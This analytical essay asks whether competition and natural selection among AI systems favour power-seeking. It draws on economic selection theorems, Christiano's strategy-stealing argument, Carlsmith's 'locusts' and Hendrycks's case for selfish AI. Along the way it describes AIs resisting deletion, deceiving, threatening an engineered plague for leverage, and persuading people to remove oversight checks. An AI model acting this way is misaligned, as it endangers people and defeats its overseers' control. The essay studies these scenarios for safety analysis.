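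The penalty also has to fall more heavily on power-seekers than on other systems. A tax that every system pays equally lowers *a* and *b* by the same amount and leaves *s* unchanged. If a regulator fines a fraction *h* of the power-seekers and, by mistake, a fraction *m* of the others, the effective penalty is c(h − m). Suppose the fine is two percentage points a year and s = 0.01. A regulator that catches 80 per cent of power-seekers and wrongly fines 20 per cent of the rest imposes an effective penalty of 0.012, which is enough to reverse the power-seekers' advantage. If it catches only 60 per cent, with the same rate of mistakes, the effective penalty is 0.008 and the power-seekers keep a small advantage.

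*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which behaving as people want slows an AI system's reproduction. People can compensate well-behaved lineages by restoring them after failures or giving them extra resources, but benefits that all lineages share give no advantage to the ones that earned them. Unless people target these rewards with a certain minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all, even when only people can restore AI lineages.

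### Advantages that change with size

So far each fund has earned the same percentage whatever its size. Suppose instead that a fund's return grows with the square root of its capital, so that a fund four times as large earns only twice as much. Two funds start equal, and one again spends a tenth of its return. The other's share then rises towards a limit of about 55 per cent. With diminishing returns of this kind, premises 3 and 6 can both hold without producing dominance, because premise 2 holds only weakly.

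A large fund could escape this limit by splitting into many small ones, and an AI system might do the same by running more copies of itself. A decline in returns across the whole market is harder to escape. The power-seekers' advantage is a tenth of the return, so it shrinks as returns fall. If returns start at 10 per cent and halve every fifty years, power-seekers who begin with half the capital never hold more than about 67 per cent.

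Increasing returns would make one fund dominant sooner but could change which fund that is. If a fund's percentage return is proportional to its size, a fund that starts a fifth larger than a rival pulls ahead even if it spends a tenth of its return and the rival reinvests everything, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. An early lead then matters more than reinvesting the whole return, so a charitable fund that started first could end up dominant.

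### Advantages that change with the competition

A strategy may also do well only while it is rare. Suppose some funds grow by swindling trusting ones. While there are few swindlers, they grow three percentage points a year faster than other funds. As they spread, they find fewer victims and meet more swindlers, and by the time they hold nearly all the capital they grow one point slower. If their advantage falls steadily as their share of capital, p, rises, it is s(p) = 0.03 − 0.04p. This reaches zero when they hold 75 per cent of the capital, and their share settles there. In this example premise 3 is true at first and becomes false as the swindlers spread.

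Ordinary prices can have a similar effect. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey for an economics dictionary, Blume and Easley (2007) describe their earlier model of firms that grow by reinvesting their profits. Prices in the model depend on how much capital each firm has, so shifts in capital between firms also change which firms are most profitable. The process need not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

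With three types, there may be no best one. Raiders take over undefended funds. Fortified funds outlast raiders, who waste money on failed attacks. Undefended funds outgrow fortified ones because they spend nothing on defence. In the general replicator equation, each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. If each type gains as much from the rival it beats as it loses to the rival that beats it, the three shares cycle for ever. If the gains are larger than the losses, the market spirals in towards an equal mixture. If the losses are larger, the swings widen, and the types take turns holding nearly the whole market for longer and longer periods.

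A real market has a limited number of funds, so a very wide swing would eventually wipe out one type. If the raiders died out first, the undefended funds would then beat the fortified ones. Cycles prevent a single winner only if the swings stay small enough. Even then, they don't necessarily refute the convergence argument, because its conclusion is about power-seekers as a class. If all three types in a cycle were ruthless, that conclusion would hold even though no single type ever won.

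Some researchers now apply the equation to language models. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measures what three types of agent with different objectives earn on average against each other, then uses the results to simulate many generations, starting with equal shares of each type. In the Coin Game, the simulated population moves mostly towards a single type. This shift is calculated from the measured payoffs by assuming that success in the game determines how many agents of each type there will be.

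In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) criticise the use of such calculations to model people learning from one another. They suspect that economists choose the replicator equation "simply because it is there". This criticism doesn't affect the two-fund example, where the equation follows from the growth rates. It matters more for AI systems, whose numbers depend on what companies decide to train and run.

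### Firms that survive

Economists have studied a version of the convergence argument, called the market selection hypothesis, for more than seventy years. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed an economics that does not assume firms know how to maximise profit. The economic system adopts some ways of doing business and discards others, whatever the reasoning behind them. A firm needs only to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian, as quoted by Blume and Easley, compares this to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". The winner may run much slower than is possible, which illustrates how premise 1 limits what selection can produce.

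Milton Friedman and others concluded that competition would leave only firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner later found a reason to doubt this, which Blume and Easley summarise. In their model, a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to withdraw as dividends. The policy with the greatest expected value for owners limits the firm's reserves, and a run of losses eventually uses up any limited reserve. Firms that follow this policy are therefore almost certain to fail, whereas firms that retain more have some chance of lasting for ever. For the convergence argument, dividends are an example of spending that serves an agent's goal but makes the agent less likely to survive.

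### The wrong kind of greed

A formula that John Kelly published in 1956 shows why the boldest competitors may not win. Suppose a gambler can bet at even money on a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads. Staking everything on heads each time gives the highest *expected* wealth, but the first tails ruins the gambler. Over many bets, wealth grows fastest if the gambler maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, because gains and losses multiply. For this coin, that means staking a fifth of one's wealth each time, which gives growth of about 2 per cent per bet. Staking half makes wealth shrink by more than 3 per cent per bet, although the odds are favourable.

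Reckless gamblers do not benefit as a group from being numerous. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued in 1991 that a few lucky ones could keep the group's share of the market growing. Blume and Easley reply that this confuses a large number of gamblers with an infinite one. If there are infinitely many, some are always lucky enough to keep the group's average up, but in a group of any fixed size the lucky streaks eventually end and the group's share falls towards zero.

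The same reasoning applies to copies of a program. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a lineage of AI agents can do disastrously if every copy takes the same action, and does better if it divides its copies between two actions. Systems that put everything into one bid for power would often resemble the gambler who stakes everything, so selection over a long period should favour more cautious power-seekers.

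### Traders that survive

In a financial market the odds are not fixed, because prices depend on what everybody bets. The clearest results concern complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) describes how wealth changes in such a market. In each round one of several states occurs, and the asset linked to that state pays out while the others become worthless. Every trader divides all their wealth among the assets. Prices cancel out when two traders are compared, so the ratio of their wealth changes only with the share of their wealth that each had put on the state that occurred.

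Let q be the true probability of each state, and α the fraction of wealth that a trader bets on it. The trader's error is the relative entropy, the sum over all states of q ln(q/α), which is zero only if the trader bets in proportion to the true probabilities. On average, the logarithm of the wealth ratio grows each round by the difference between the two traders' errors. This difference corresponds to *s* in the replicator equation. For example, if it rains in 60 per cent of rounds, a trader who bets 60 per cent on rain has an error of zero, and one who bets 70 per cent has an error of about 0.023. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader can expect to hold 99 per cent of the total after about 200 rounds.

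Real traders also spend. Blume and Easley combine spending and accuracy in a survival index,

ln β − relative entropy,

where β, the discount factor, is the weight a trader gives to the next period's consumption relative to this period's. A trader with logarithmic utility (for whom each doubling of consumption is worth the same) saves exactly the fraction β of their wealth. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market vanish, in the sense that their consumption falls towards zero. Patience can make up for error. A trader who puts 70 per cent on rain but saves 99 per cent of their wealth has an index of about −0.033, and beats a perfectly accurate trader who saves 96 per cent and has an index of −0.041.

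Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) and Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) established the general result that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those whose beliefs become correct survive. Blume and Easley's proof compares how much two traders would value one more unit of consumption. If their survival indices differ, the ratio of these values grows exponentially. Because total consumption is limited, the ratio can keep growing only if the trader with the lower index consumes less and less. Attitude to risk affects how quickly that happens, but cannot prevent it.

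This seems to contradict an earlier theorem, but the two results rest on different assumptions about saving. Sandroni notes that Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that traders who maximise expected log wealth, as Kelly recommended, end up with all the wealth. If nobody followed that rule, traders with worse predictions could prosper more than traders with better ones. The 1992 theorem assumes that all traders save by the same rule, so only their choice of assets can make one richer than another. In the later models they also choose how much to save, and saving more can make up for a portfolio that grows more slowly.

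The savings result is the best mathematical support for premise 3. If two traders are equally accurate, the one who spends a larger fraction of their wealth ends up with a share of total wealth that shrinks towards zero, however small the difference in spending. But competition in these models selects for patience and accuracy, which don't imply seeking power. A patient trader may be saving to build a hospital. The models also leave out most of what people fear from power-seeking, since traders cannot rob one another, lobby governments or deliberately influence prices. They leave out taxes on the winners too.

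Blume and Easley find that in a growing economy the index gains a further term, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to the trader. Traders for whom it loses value quickly see little point in saving for a future in which they will be rich anyway, so they spend more now. At 3 per cent growth a year, a moderate difference in this respect can amount to three percentage points a year, three times the advantage in the two-fund example. People who expect AI to transform the economy usually expect very fast growth, so the theorem for bounded economies may be a poor guide to the case they have in mind.

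### Slow learners and missing markets

Traders who have to learn the probabilities can vanish because of very small differences in performance. Easley and colleagues measure a trader's regret, the amount by which the logarithm of their wealth falls short of what the best fixed rule would have achieved in hindsight. A trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant amount. Many learning algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of time, which computer scientists normally count as a success. But such a learner vanishes in competition with a Bayesian who starts with a finite list of models that includes the true one and updates their probabilities correctly.

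These takeovers can be extremely slow. A Bayesian who must estimate one more number than a rival falls behind by a ratio that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, the ratio takes about 9,800 rounds to reach 99 to 1 and about a million to reach 999 to 1. A theorem about who survives in the limit may therefore have little to do with any period people care about, which makes premise 6 very demanding.

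The Bayesian's advantage is also fragile. If the list leaves out the true model, even if it includes a very close one, the Bayesian's errors add up and the slower, more flexible learner drives the Bayesian out. A change in the underlying probabilities can do similar damage even when all the models are on the list. Easley and colleagues suggest keeping a little weight on every model, so that the trader can recover if an old one becomes relevant again. In a changing world, selection may therefore favour systems that devote some of their capacity to possibilities that currently look useless.

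All of these results change if markets are incomplete, meaning that traders cannot bet on some events. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset. One trader correctly believes that it will double in value each period, and another wrongly believes that it will triple and therefore saves more. The accurate trader would like to bet against the optimist, but no asset allows it, so the optimist's mistake costs them nothing and their wealth grows faster because they save more. The accurate trader's share of the two traders' combined wealth falls from one half to less than 2 per cent in ten periods. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that the accurate trader's advantage in complete markets depends on being able to bet against traders who are wrong.

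Coury and Sciubba found that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, at least some of them wrong, whatever the traders' discount factors. Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can insure against most political decisions or sell short a rival laboratory's private plans. A company that is wildly optimistic about AI and invests accordingly might therefore outgrow one that judges AI's prospects correctly and spends more of its income on other things.

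## Does competition select for wanting power or only for pursuing it?

In the two-fund example, A reinvests everything and B gives a fifth of its income to hospitals every year. Suppose a third fund, C, also exists only to build hospitals, but reinvests everything for 250 years before it builds any. Until then, C grows at the same rate as A. When C starts to spend, it has about 98 times as much capital as B, and nearly 400 times as much as B has given away.

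Premise 3 is that pursuing anything other than power slows growth. C pursues something else throughout and grows no more slowly. Selection depends on what agents do, so it cannot favour a fund that wants capital for its own sake over one that wants it for hospitals while the two behave alike. In the theorems on market selection, markets likewise favour patient traders, whatever they are saving for.

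This is the strongest objection to premise 3, because it holds even if almost everything else in the argument is correct. But it applies only to agents that care about the distant future roughly as much as the present. For example, a fund that would much rather have one hospital today than a hundred in 250 years has no reason to wait.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant described how AI systems might lose any concern they had for people. AIs would build other AIs that vary slightly in how much they care about humans, and those best at seizing resources and at building successors with the same ability would multiply. Very slight concern would be the easiest to lose. A second participant replied that this process ultimately selects only for caring *mostly* about long-run power. An AI with that priority can still care a little about people,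 because it will do whatever it needs to keep its power.

When asked whether this described them, the second participant said that it did, to about 98 per cent, in the sense of wanting people with similar values to have power in the long run. Critics objected that natural selection often removes creatures that invest in the distant future, because a creature has to survive the present first. They added that humans are kind because tribes once rewarded kindness and it now feels good, not because anyone calculates the returns.

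The second participant then narrowed the claim. An AI that cared mostly about long-run power could still survive if it understood that it also had to survive the present. Other kinds of agent might survive as well. If the pressure never stopped, every system would eventually have to act much like one that cares only about long-run power, but its motives could be different. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it means that selection alone does not support plex's conclusion that the winners will want power for its own sake.

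Even a concern that an AI acts on during the contest may last a long time if it uses few resources. Suppose an AI earns 10 per cent a year and spends a millionth of that on people. By the replicator equation, rivals that spend nothing on people would need about 46 million years to go from half of total resources to 99 per cent. The second participant allowed for an exception if AIs raced so hard that the heat from their power plants boiled the oceans. Keeping people alive would then require enormous shelters, and a millionth of an AI's attention would not be enough to provide them.

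### Stealing the winning strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, turns the objection into a general principle. The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. An extra mark never hurts the player who has it, so both players would win, which is impossible.

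Christiano imagines a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and AI systems with other goals control 1 per cent. Using an argument of Jessica Taylor's, he divides the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs and as effective as they are at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs, so people should keep 99 per cent of the total.

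The assumption is that for any strategy the AIs could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that gains about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which matters because people do not yet know what they will want. The assumption looks safe for most ways of getting rich, since an AI that works for people can make the same investments as its rival and give them the profits. Carlsmith's example is a utilitarian who wants to maximise happiness and an AI that wants to maximise paperclips. They fight the same wars and strike the same deals, and differ only in what they make at the end.

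If the assumption holds, values that begin with 1 per cent of the world's resources should keep about 1 per cent but not gain more. But a minority cannot copy everything a majority does, because favouring partners who share one's values works better when there are more of them.

Christiano has no clean proof of the assumption. He offers it as a sensible default and lists eleven ways it may fail. He worries most that people will learn to build capable AI without learning to give it the goals they want. If every capable AI turns out to have the goal of making paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for people who want paperclips. Large organisations raise a milder version of the same problem, since they may run more effectively on short-term targets than on what their members care about.

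Some strategies suit only a minority. If 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 per cent gain nothing by making the same threat. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being very serious. Agents who do not mind destroying the world can also use profitable but dangerous technologies that others avoid. He thinks this matters less, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. AIs whose goals are easy to write down may also form more effective coalitions than people do, because they can agree on compromises more easily. He worries less about human values drifting between generations, partly because later generations may know better, and he gives little weight to strange possibilities involving simulated worlds.

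The list also includes people's concern for the present. If the AIs devote all their resources to the long run and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AIs' share of influence could rise from 1 per cent to about 10. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which the funds illustrate. A fund that gives away a fifth of its *capital* on the first day, and reinvests everything after that, holds about 44 per cent of its and A's combined total for as long as the contest lasts, whereas B's share keeps shrinking because it gives away a fifth of its *income* every year. People can therefore provide for the present without steadily losing influence over the future, if they divide their resources once and never spend the long-run part on the present. One commenter thought that even a single loss of this kind could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

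### Burning the cosmic commons

Much of the debate about patience concerns space, where competition could continue for millions of years with nobody in charge. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), modelled settlers who spread from star to star. Small craft called seeds land at an unoccupied "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. Settlers have varied or changeable values, their colonies act independently, and the process lasts a very long time. Apart from the setting, these assumptions are largely premises 1, 2, 5 and 6.

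Let x be the distance from one colony to the next, T the time between founding the two, and G the average number of a colony's seeds that survive the journey. Settlers at the very front of the wave maximise the speed x/T while keeping G at 1 or above. Suppose a colony at the front launches a thousand seeds and a hundred arrive. It could have launched fewer seeds earlier, or flown them faster and lost more of them, and still have left a successor further ahead. Settlers who did so would overtake it and become the new front. This continues until nobody can go faster without G falling below 1. By then only one seed in the thousand survives, and nearly everything the front produces goes into moving faster.

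A settler who ultimately wants a universe of happy people can join this race too. The craft has to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but these weigh almost nothing compared with the engines, fuel and navigation data. If they slow the craft by one part in a trillion, it will be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. That lag would be decisive over an infinite distance, but because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are within reach, and the race ends before the lag matters.

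Selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper about settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to work. Craft that fly straight to distant galaxies would go through only a few generations. However, the paper's long-range model is not designed for maximum speed, and competition among the settlers might push them towards other strategies.

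Hanson's own model allows large quiet regions with vast unused resources behind the front. He expects the few settlers left there to hurry after the others, but a patient settler with no chance of catching up would do better to stay and build.

### Locusts

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" conflates. The first is negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than they would be under some available alternative. The second is the failure of strategy-stealing, in which good values lose to other values and the winners may have nothing to regret.

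If the utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser race across the universe as Hanson describes, their contest is negative-sum, because each burns galaxies it would prefer to use. Each would slow down if the other did. Arms races have the same structure, since both sides would be better off with smaller arsenals. Bargaining can solve such problems because everyone wants the solution, but they still have to trust one another to keep to it. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make promises more credible. Coordination also matters in Hanson's *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), where the kinds of settler that prevail depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

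Carlsmith calls an agent's values locust-like if the agent wants only growth and the fastest use of resources. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets a settler reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The paperclip maximiser would much prefer to turn the galaxy into paperclips, so it would sign a treaty against burning. A locust would refuse, because it has no other use for the galaxy and the other settlers have nothing to offer in exchange. Locusts would also be glad to build weapons, so no agreement could end an arms race with them.

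Patience helps less here because it depends on resources lasting until the end. C can wait 250 years because unspent capital remains available, but a galaxy that C burned would be gone.

A patient settler would still burn a galaxy to win more than one elsewhere. If burning it would win only half a galaxy on average, a locust would burn it but the patient settler would not. The locust gains territory each time, but the patient settler has chosen correctly by its own standards, since it keeps a whole galaxy and gives up half of one. The patient settler loses badly only if locusts can use their extra territory to take what it has kept.

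Much therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, commented on the talk that defence is probably easier in most respects, and put the likelihood at perhaps 80 per cent. On that basis, Greenblatt estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the value of the future. This estimate assumes that nearly all the value would be lost if attack is easier, and almost none if defence is.

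In the discussion that followed, the main reason people gave for expecting defence to win was distance. Whoever reaches a star system first can protect it with a small part of its resources, unless an attacker sends far more. But the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge. Nobody has fought such a war, so these are guesses, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about them. Greenblatt also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If it is possible, agents with very few resources might be able to trigger it, so somebody would have to police it everywhere.

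### Other handicaps

Locusts are an extreme case. Carlsmith also lists more ordinary ways in which good values might put those who hold them at a disadvantage.

Some agents have moral constraints and will not lie, cheat or steal even when it would help them. C can put off building hospitals until after the contest, but a constraint such as honesty applies during it. Honesty often helps an agent compete, since partners prefer agents they can trust, but an agent that is honest only when it helps has no such constraint. A winning strategy that involves cruelty or tyranny raises a similar problem, because the suffering will already have happened by the time the contest ends. A utilitarian who accepts that suffering for the sake of a larger reward has become a ruthless competitor. Carlsmith does not think the success of liberal societies settles the matter, because that evidence covers only about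 a century and a few of the possible ways to organise politics.

Agents that want people to flourish also have to keep them alive. In Christiano's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips gains an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. People could go into cold storage until the danger passed, but most would hate to, and Christiano thinks it will almost certainly be unnecessary. Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on a lot of complicated infrastructure.

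An AI whose goal is whatever its owner wants is also vulnerable to persuasion, because a rival can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. Owners could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would accept this. Some ideals may also spread more easily than others. Christiano imagines that a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, could win more converts than a subtle one. He considers this more important than the danger to people's lives, because it could matter before powerful AI exists.

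Preventing value drift, the gradual change of an agent's values or those of its successors, also takes resources. Carlsmith suggests that an agent which does not care what its successors want could use those resources for growth instead. This growth would not necessarily promote the agent's own values, since its successors might come to want anything. The advantage therefore favours indifference to drift, but does not by itself favour any particular goal.

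Careful agents may also lose to careless ones. An agent that stops to reflect may discover that its best strategy causes terrible suffering, while a rival that never considers the question carries on. Much reflection can wait until the contest is over, which is why Christiano wants influence to be flexible, but some steps are hard to reverse. Greenblatt's example is a race to launch space probes, which could penalise anyone who wanted to think first and make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere.

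A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that an AI that defers to people will also defer to their mistakes, and that people may not understand the strategies they need to copy. Christiano replied that people could give the AI a very general instruction, such as to acquire flexible influence for them to use. This would let them benefit from strategies they do not understand, but only if the AI really is working for them.

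In answer to a question, Carlsmith conceded that his way of arguing is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose the rival from all possible value systems. A competitor with bad values might still have scruples, or weak dependants to protect. Good values can lose only to rivals that actually appear, and those may not include locusts.

### When means become ends

Carlsmith thinks competition could gradually produce a locust, though it is hard to see why anybody would build one deliberately. Agents at first want money, territory and knowledge as means to other things. If an agent that starts to want them for their own sake does slightly better than its rivals, the population shifts slightly towards locust-like values, and such shifts add up. He adds that Land thinks capitalism already works this way.

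Patient agents are supposed to behave just as locusts do, so the locusts' slight advantage needs an explanation. One possibility is that an agent that wants power only as a means has to keep working out that more power would serve its goal, and it may get the answer wrong or start using its resources too early. A squirrel buries nuts because its ancestors with a direct urge to hoard left more offspring. They could not have calculated how many descendants a full store would bring. This advantage should shrink as agents get better at reasoning, and it might be close to zero for a very intelligent AI.

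Agents could also come to want power for its own sake even if wanting it gave them no advantage. C's interest in hospitals has no effect on what it does during the contest, so selection neither removes nor preserves that interest. Cave fish lose their eyes over many generations, partly because mutations that damage the eyes no longer harm them. Suppose that, similarly, one successor in a thousand loses its goal and just keeps accumulating power, and that none regains it. After about 700 generations, half of all lineages will have lost the goal, though none has grown faster than any other.

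AI systems have better protection against this than fish do. Software can compare several copies of a goal and correct any that differ, which could make accidental changes many orders of magnitude rarer than mutations in living things. But this method protects only exact copies, not successors that keep learning or that engineers train from scratch. The objection to premise 3 depends heavily on premise 4, because patient agents keep their goals only if they pass them on more reliably than selection requires.

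### If values can wait

If the objection succeeds, competition still fills the world with agents that pursue power, but it no longer follows that they all want power for its own sake. Patient agents with different goals would keep roughly the shares they started with, so the long-run future would depend less on selection than on which goals the early patient agents had. For example, selection would be no more likely to eliminate a patient AI that wanted paperclips than one that wanted human happiness.

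People who are alive during the contest gain little from this. A patient AI that intends to create trillions of happy beings in a billion years might use up the Earth, just as a locust would, if that improved its chances. To spare these particular people, the AI would have to care about them enough to accept a disadvantage while it was still competing.

Many human values cannot be postponed either. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk distinguished two things people call values. The values of animals and traditional cultures are largely strategies for surviving and spreading, while those of a utilitarian or a paperclip maximiser are goals that need not have anything to do with survival. Only the second kind is easy to postpone. People can save money now and build a hospital later, but a community that gave up its language, festivals and day of rest for 250 years would have nobody left who knew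 how to resume them.

Patient agents also need the contest to end. If C begins to build hospitals while A is still reinvesting everything, C falls behind as B did, only later. If A never stops, C may wait forever without building anything, and its goal then makes no difference to the world. C can safely start building only when there is nothing left to compete for, when A has made a binding promise to stop, or when A can no longer take what C owns.

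## Are AI systems evolving by natural selection or being bred by people?

Nobody oversees the competition between funds or between settlers in space, so whatever grows fastest spreads. But companies today choose which AI model to release, how many copies to run and which version to develop further, much as farmers choose which cattle to breed. Thousands of years of such choices have made cattle tamer. If AI development resembles farming, systems that seek power will spread only where people want them to or fail to notice that they seek power.

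### From Lewontin to selfish machines

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that people will have less say than this suggests. His first main premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens whatever safety measures people try to apply. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

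Hendrycks first checks that AI meets Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because users want different things: armies want agents for defence, corporations want profit, and individuals want assistants that suit them. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, requires only that each generation resemble the last. Copying a model achieves this, as does adjusting it or training a new one to imitate it. Even when engineers train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Finally, some systems spread more than others because customers prefer them and competitors imitate them.

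These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks also applies them to web browsers, which raise no fears of a takeover. The argument therefore depends mostly on which traits selection favours.

"Selfish" is used here as a technical term for behaviour that helps an organism or system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly in this sense. By that standard, the washing machines that put laundresses out of work were also selfish. The definition is so broad that a population of AIs could be selfish without seeking power.

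Hendrycks argues separately that competition favours dangerous traits. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they do better whenever breaking the law is profitable. If companies copy the agents that earn most, the weaker rule spreads. Hendrycks expects deception, self-preservation and power-seeking to spread for similar reasons. Meanwhile, companies remove human checks that have found nothing wrong for months, because checking costs money. This gives selfish agents more freedom, which they can use to persuade people to remove more checks.

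The argument about extra options is sound only if the agent judges well when to use them and customers won't pay more for an agent without them. They might pay much more, because an agent that cheats when it can get away with it may also cheat its owner. Premise 3 has the same weakness, and whether it matters depends on how often people discover the cheating.

Animals sometimes help one another, mainly when they are relatives or when the helper can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms will protect us from AIs that surpass us, because such AIs would not be our relatives and might eventually need nothing from us. He also expects selection to work quickly, because AI generations could take minutes, and millions could pass within a human lifetime.

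### What multiplies?

Hendrycks extends natural selection beyond biology by appealing to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)] / average w.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, and Δz is the average difference between that individual and its successors. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors, so this term measures selection. The other term measures all changes in the trait between individuals and their successors, including those engineers make.

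Suppose half of all AI agents are ruthless, and each ruthless agent leaves twelve successors for every ten that a scrupulous one leaves. Selection alone would raise the ruthless share from 50 to about 55 per cent in one generation. If engineers also retrain the successors and make one in five of the ruthless ones scrupulous, the share falls to about 44 per cent, even though the market still favours ruthless agents.

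People can therefore steer AI evolution by deciding which systems multiply and how successors differ from their predecessors. They may lose one kind of control and keep the other. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case in which people control fitness, by deciding which systems get computing resources, but the programs determine what their own descendants are like.

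Anyone using the equation has to decide what counts as an individual. In Hendrycks's browser example, Internet Explorer lost its users and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Microsoft survived and now promotes Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. The individual could be the product, which died out, the firm, which survived, or the technology, which spread to Microsoft from its rival. AI has at least as many candidates for the individual.

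| What multiplies | How it spreads | What successors inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned | Somebody, or some program, copies the file | Everything, until somebody retrains the model |
| Prompts and tools that surround a model | Users copy and rewrite them | Instructions and habits, even on a different model |
| Products | Customers adopt them and rivals imitate them | Whatever features sell |
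| Firms | They reinvest profits and others copy their methods | Training methods, policies and priorities |

Selection among copies of a model's weights can favour the opposite of what selection among product lines favours. Weights that successfully resist deletion leave more copies. But a company can improve a product line faster if its models give way to their successors, so competition among products can favour models that let people switch them off. Resistance to deletion would spread only if copies could survive without the company's consent.

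If selection acts on firms, the disposition in premise 4 may not be in the models. When a company wins by neglecting safety, competitors can copy its methods even if their models share no weights with its own. The result would be an industry of reckless firms, which may or may not build power-seeking AI.

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's language models as a case of persistence without descent. Companies retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models do not reproduce independently. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, and contrasts it with AI lineages that would copy themselves, vary and evolve. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing among existing variants from passing on what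 those variants have learned. It adds a third process, in which the agents direct the search for improvements.

### Degrees of Darwinism

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would evolve past us and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote Butler in their 2025 reply to Hendrycks, but use the comparison with dogs to reach a more comforting conclusion.

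Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but regard these as a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which places populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Bacteria in a dish are close to the textbook case. Empires and most computer viruses are further away, because empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and the viruses reproduce but do not mutate.

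AI development differs from textbook natural selection in several ways. New variants may come from engineers who expect particular results, whereas mutations in DNA are copying errors. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a model can inherit traits from many sources besides its direct predecessor. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents with some foresight direct the process.

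A less Darwinian process is not always safer. Borrowing mixes lineages, which weakens selection between them, but it also lets a successful trait reach every company within months. Bacteria exchange genes for antibiotic resistance in a similar way, which makes them harder to control. Foresight speeds up adaptation towards the goals of whichever agent has it, and Boudry and Friederich themselves expect that this agent may one day be a self-improving AI. The safety of the process depends on who directs it and what they are trying to get.

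This is why domestication is central to their reply. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces the usual definition of domestication, reproduction under human control, to the nineteenth century. Breeders used that control to remove aggression from dogs. People usually kill a dog that attacks somebody, or at least do not let it breed, as a popular version of the argument on HumanProgress points out, so the fittest dogs are friendly. Intense competition therefore need not produce ruthless competitors, because fitness depends on which traits are rewarded.

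Boudry and Friederich think most of those who judge AI systems currently reward obedience. Customers want helpful systems, regulators want safe ones, and companies compete to provide them. This is a strong argument against inferring selfishness directly from competition. If they are right, an AI system's growth would depend partly on pleasing people, as in Alexander's coffee trade, and pursuing power could even slow that growth.

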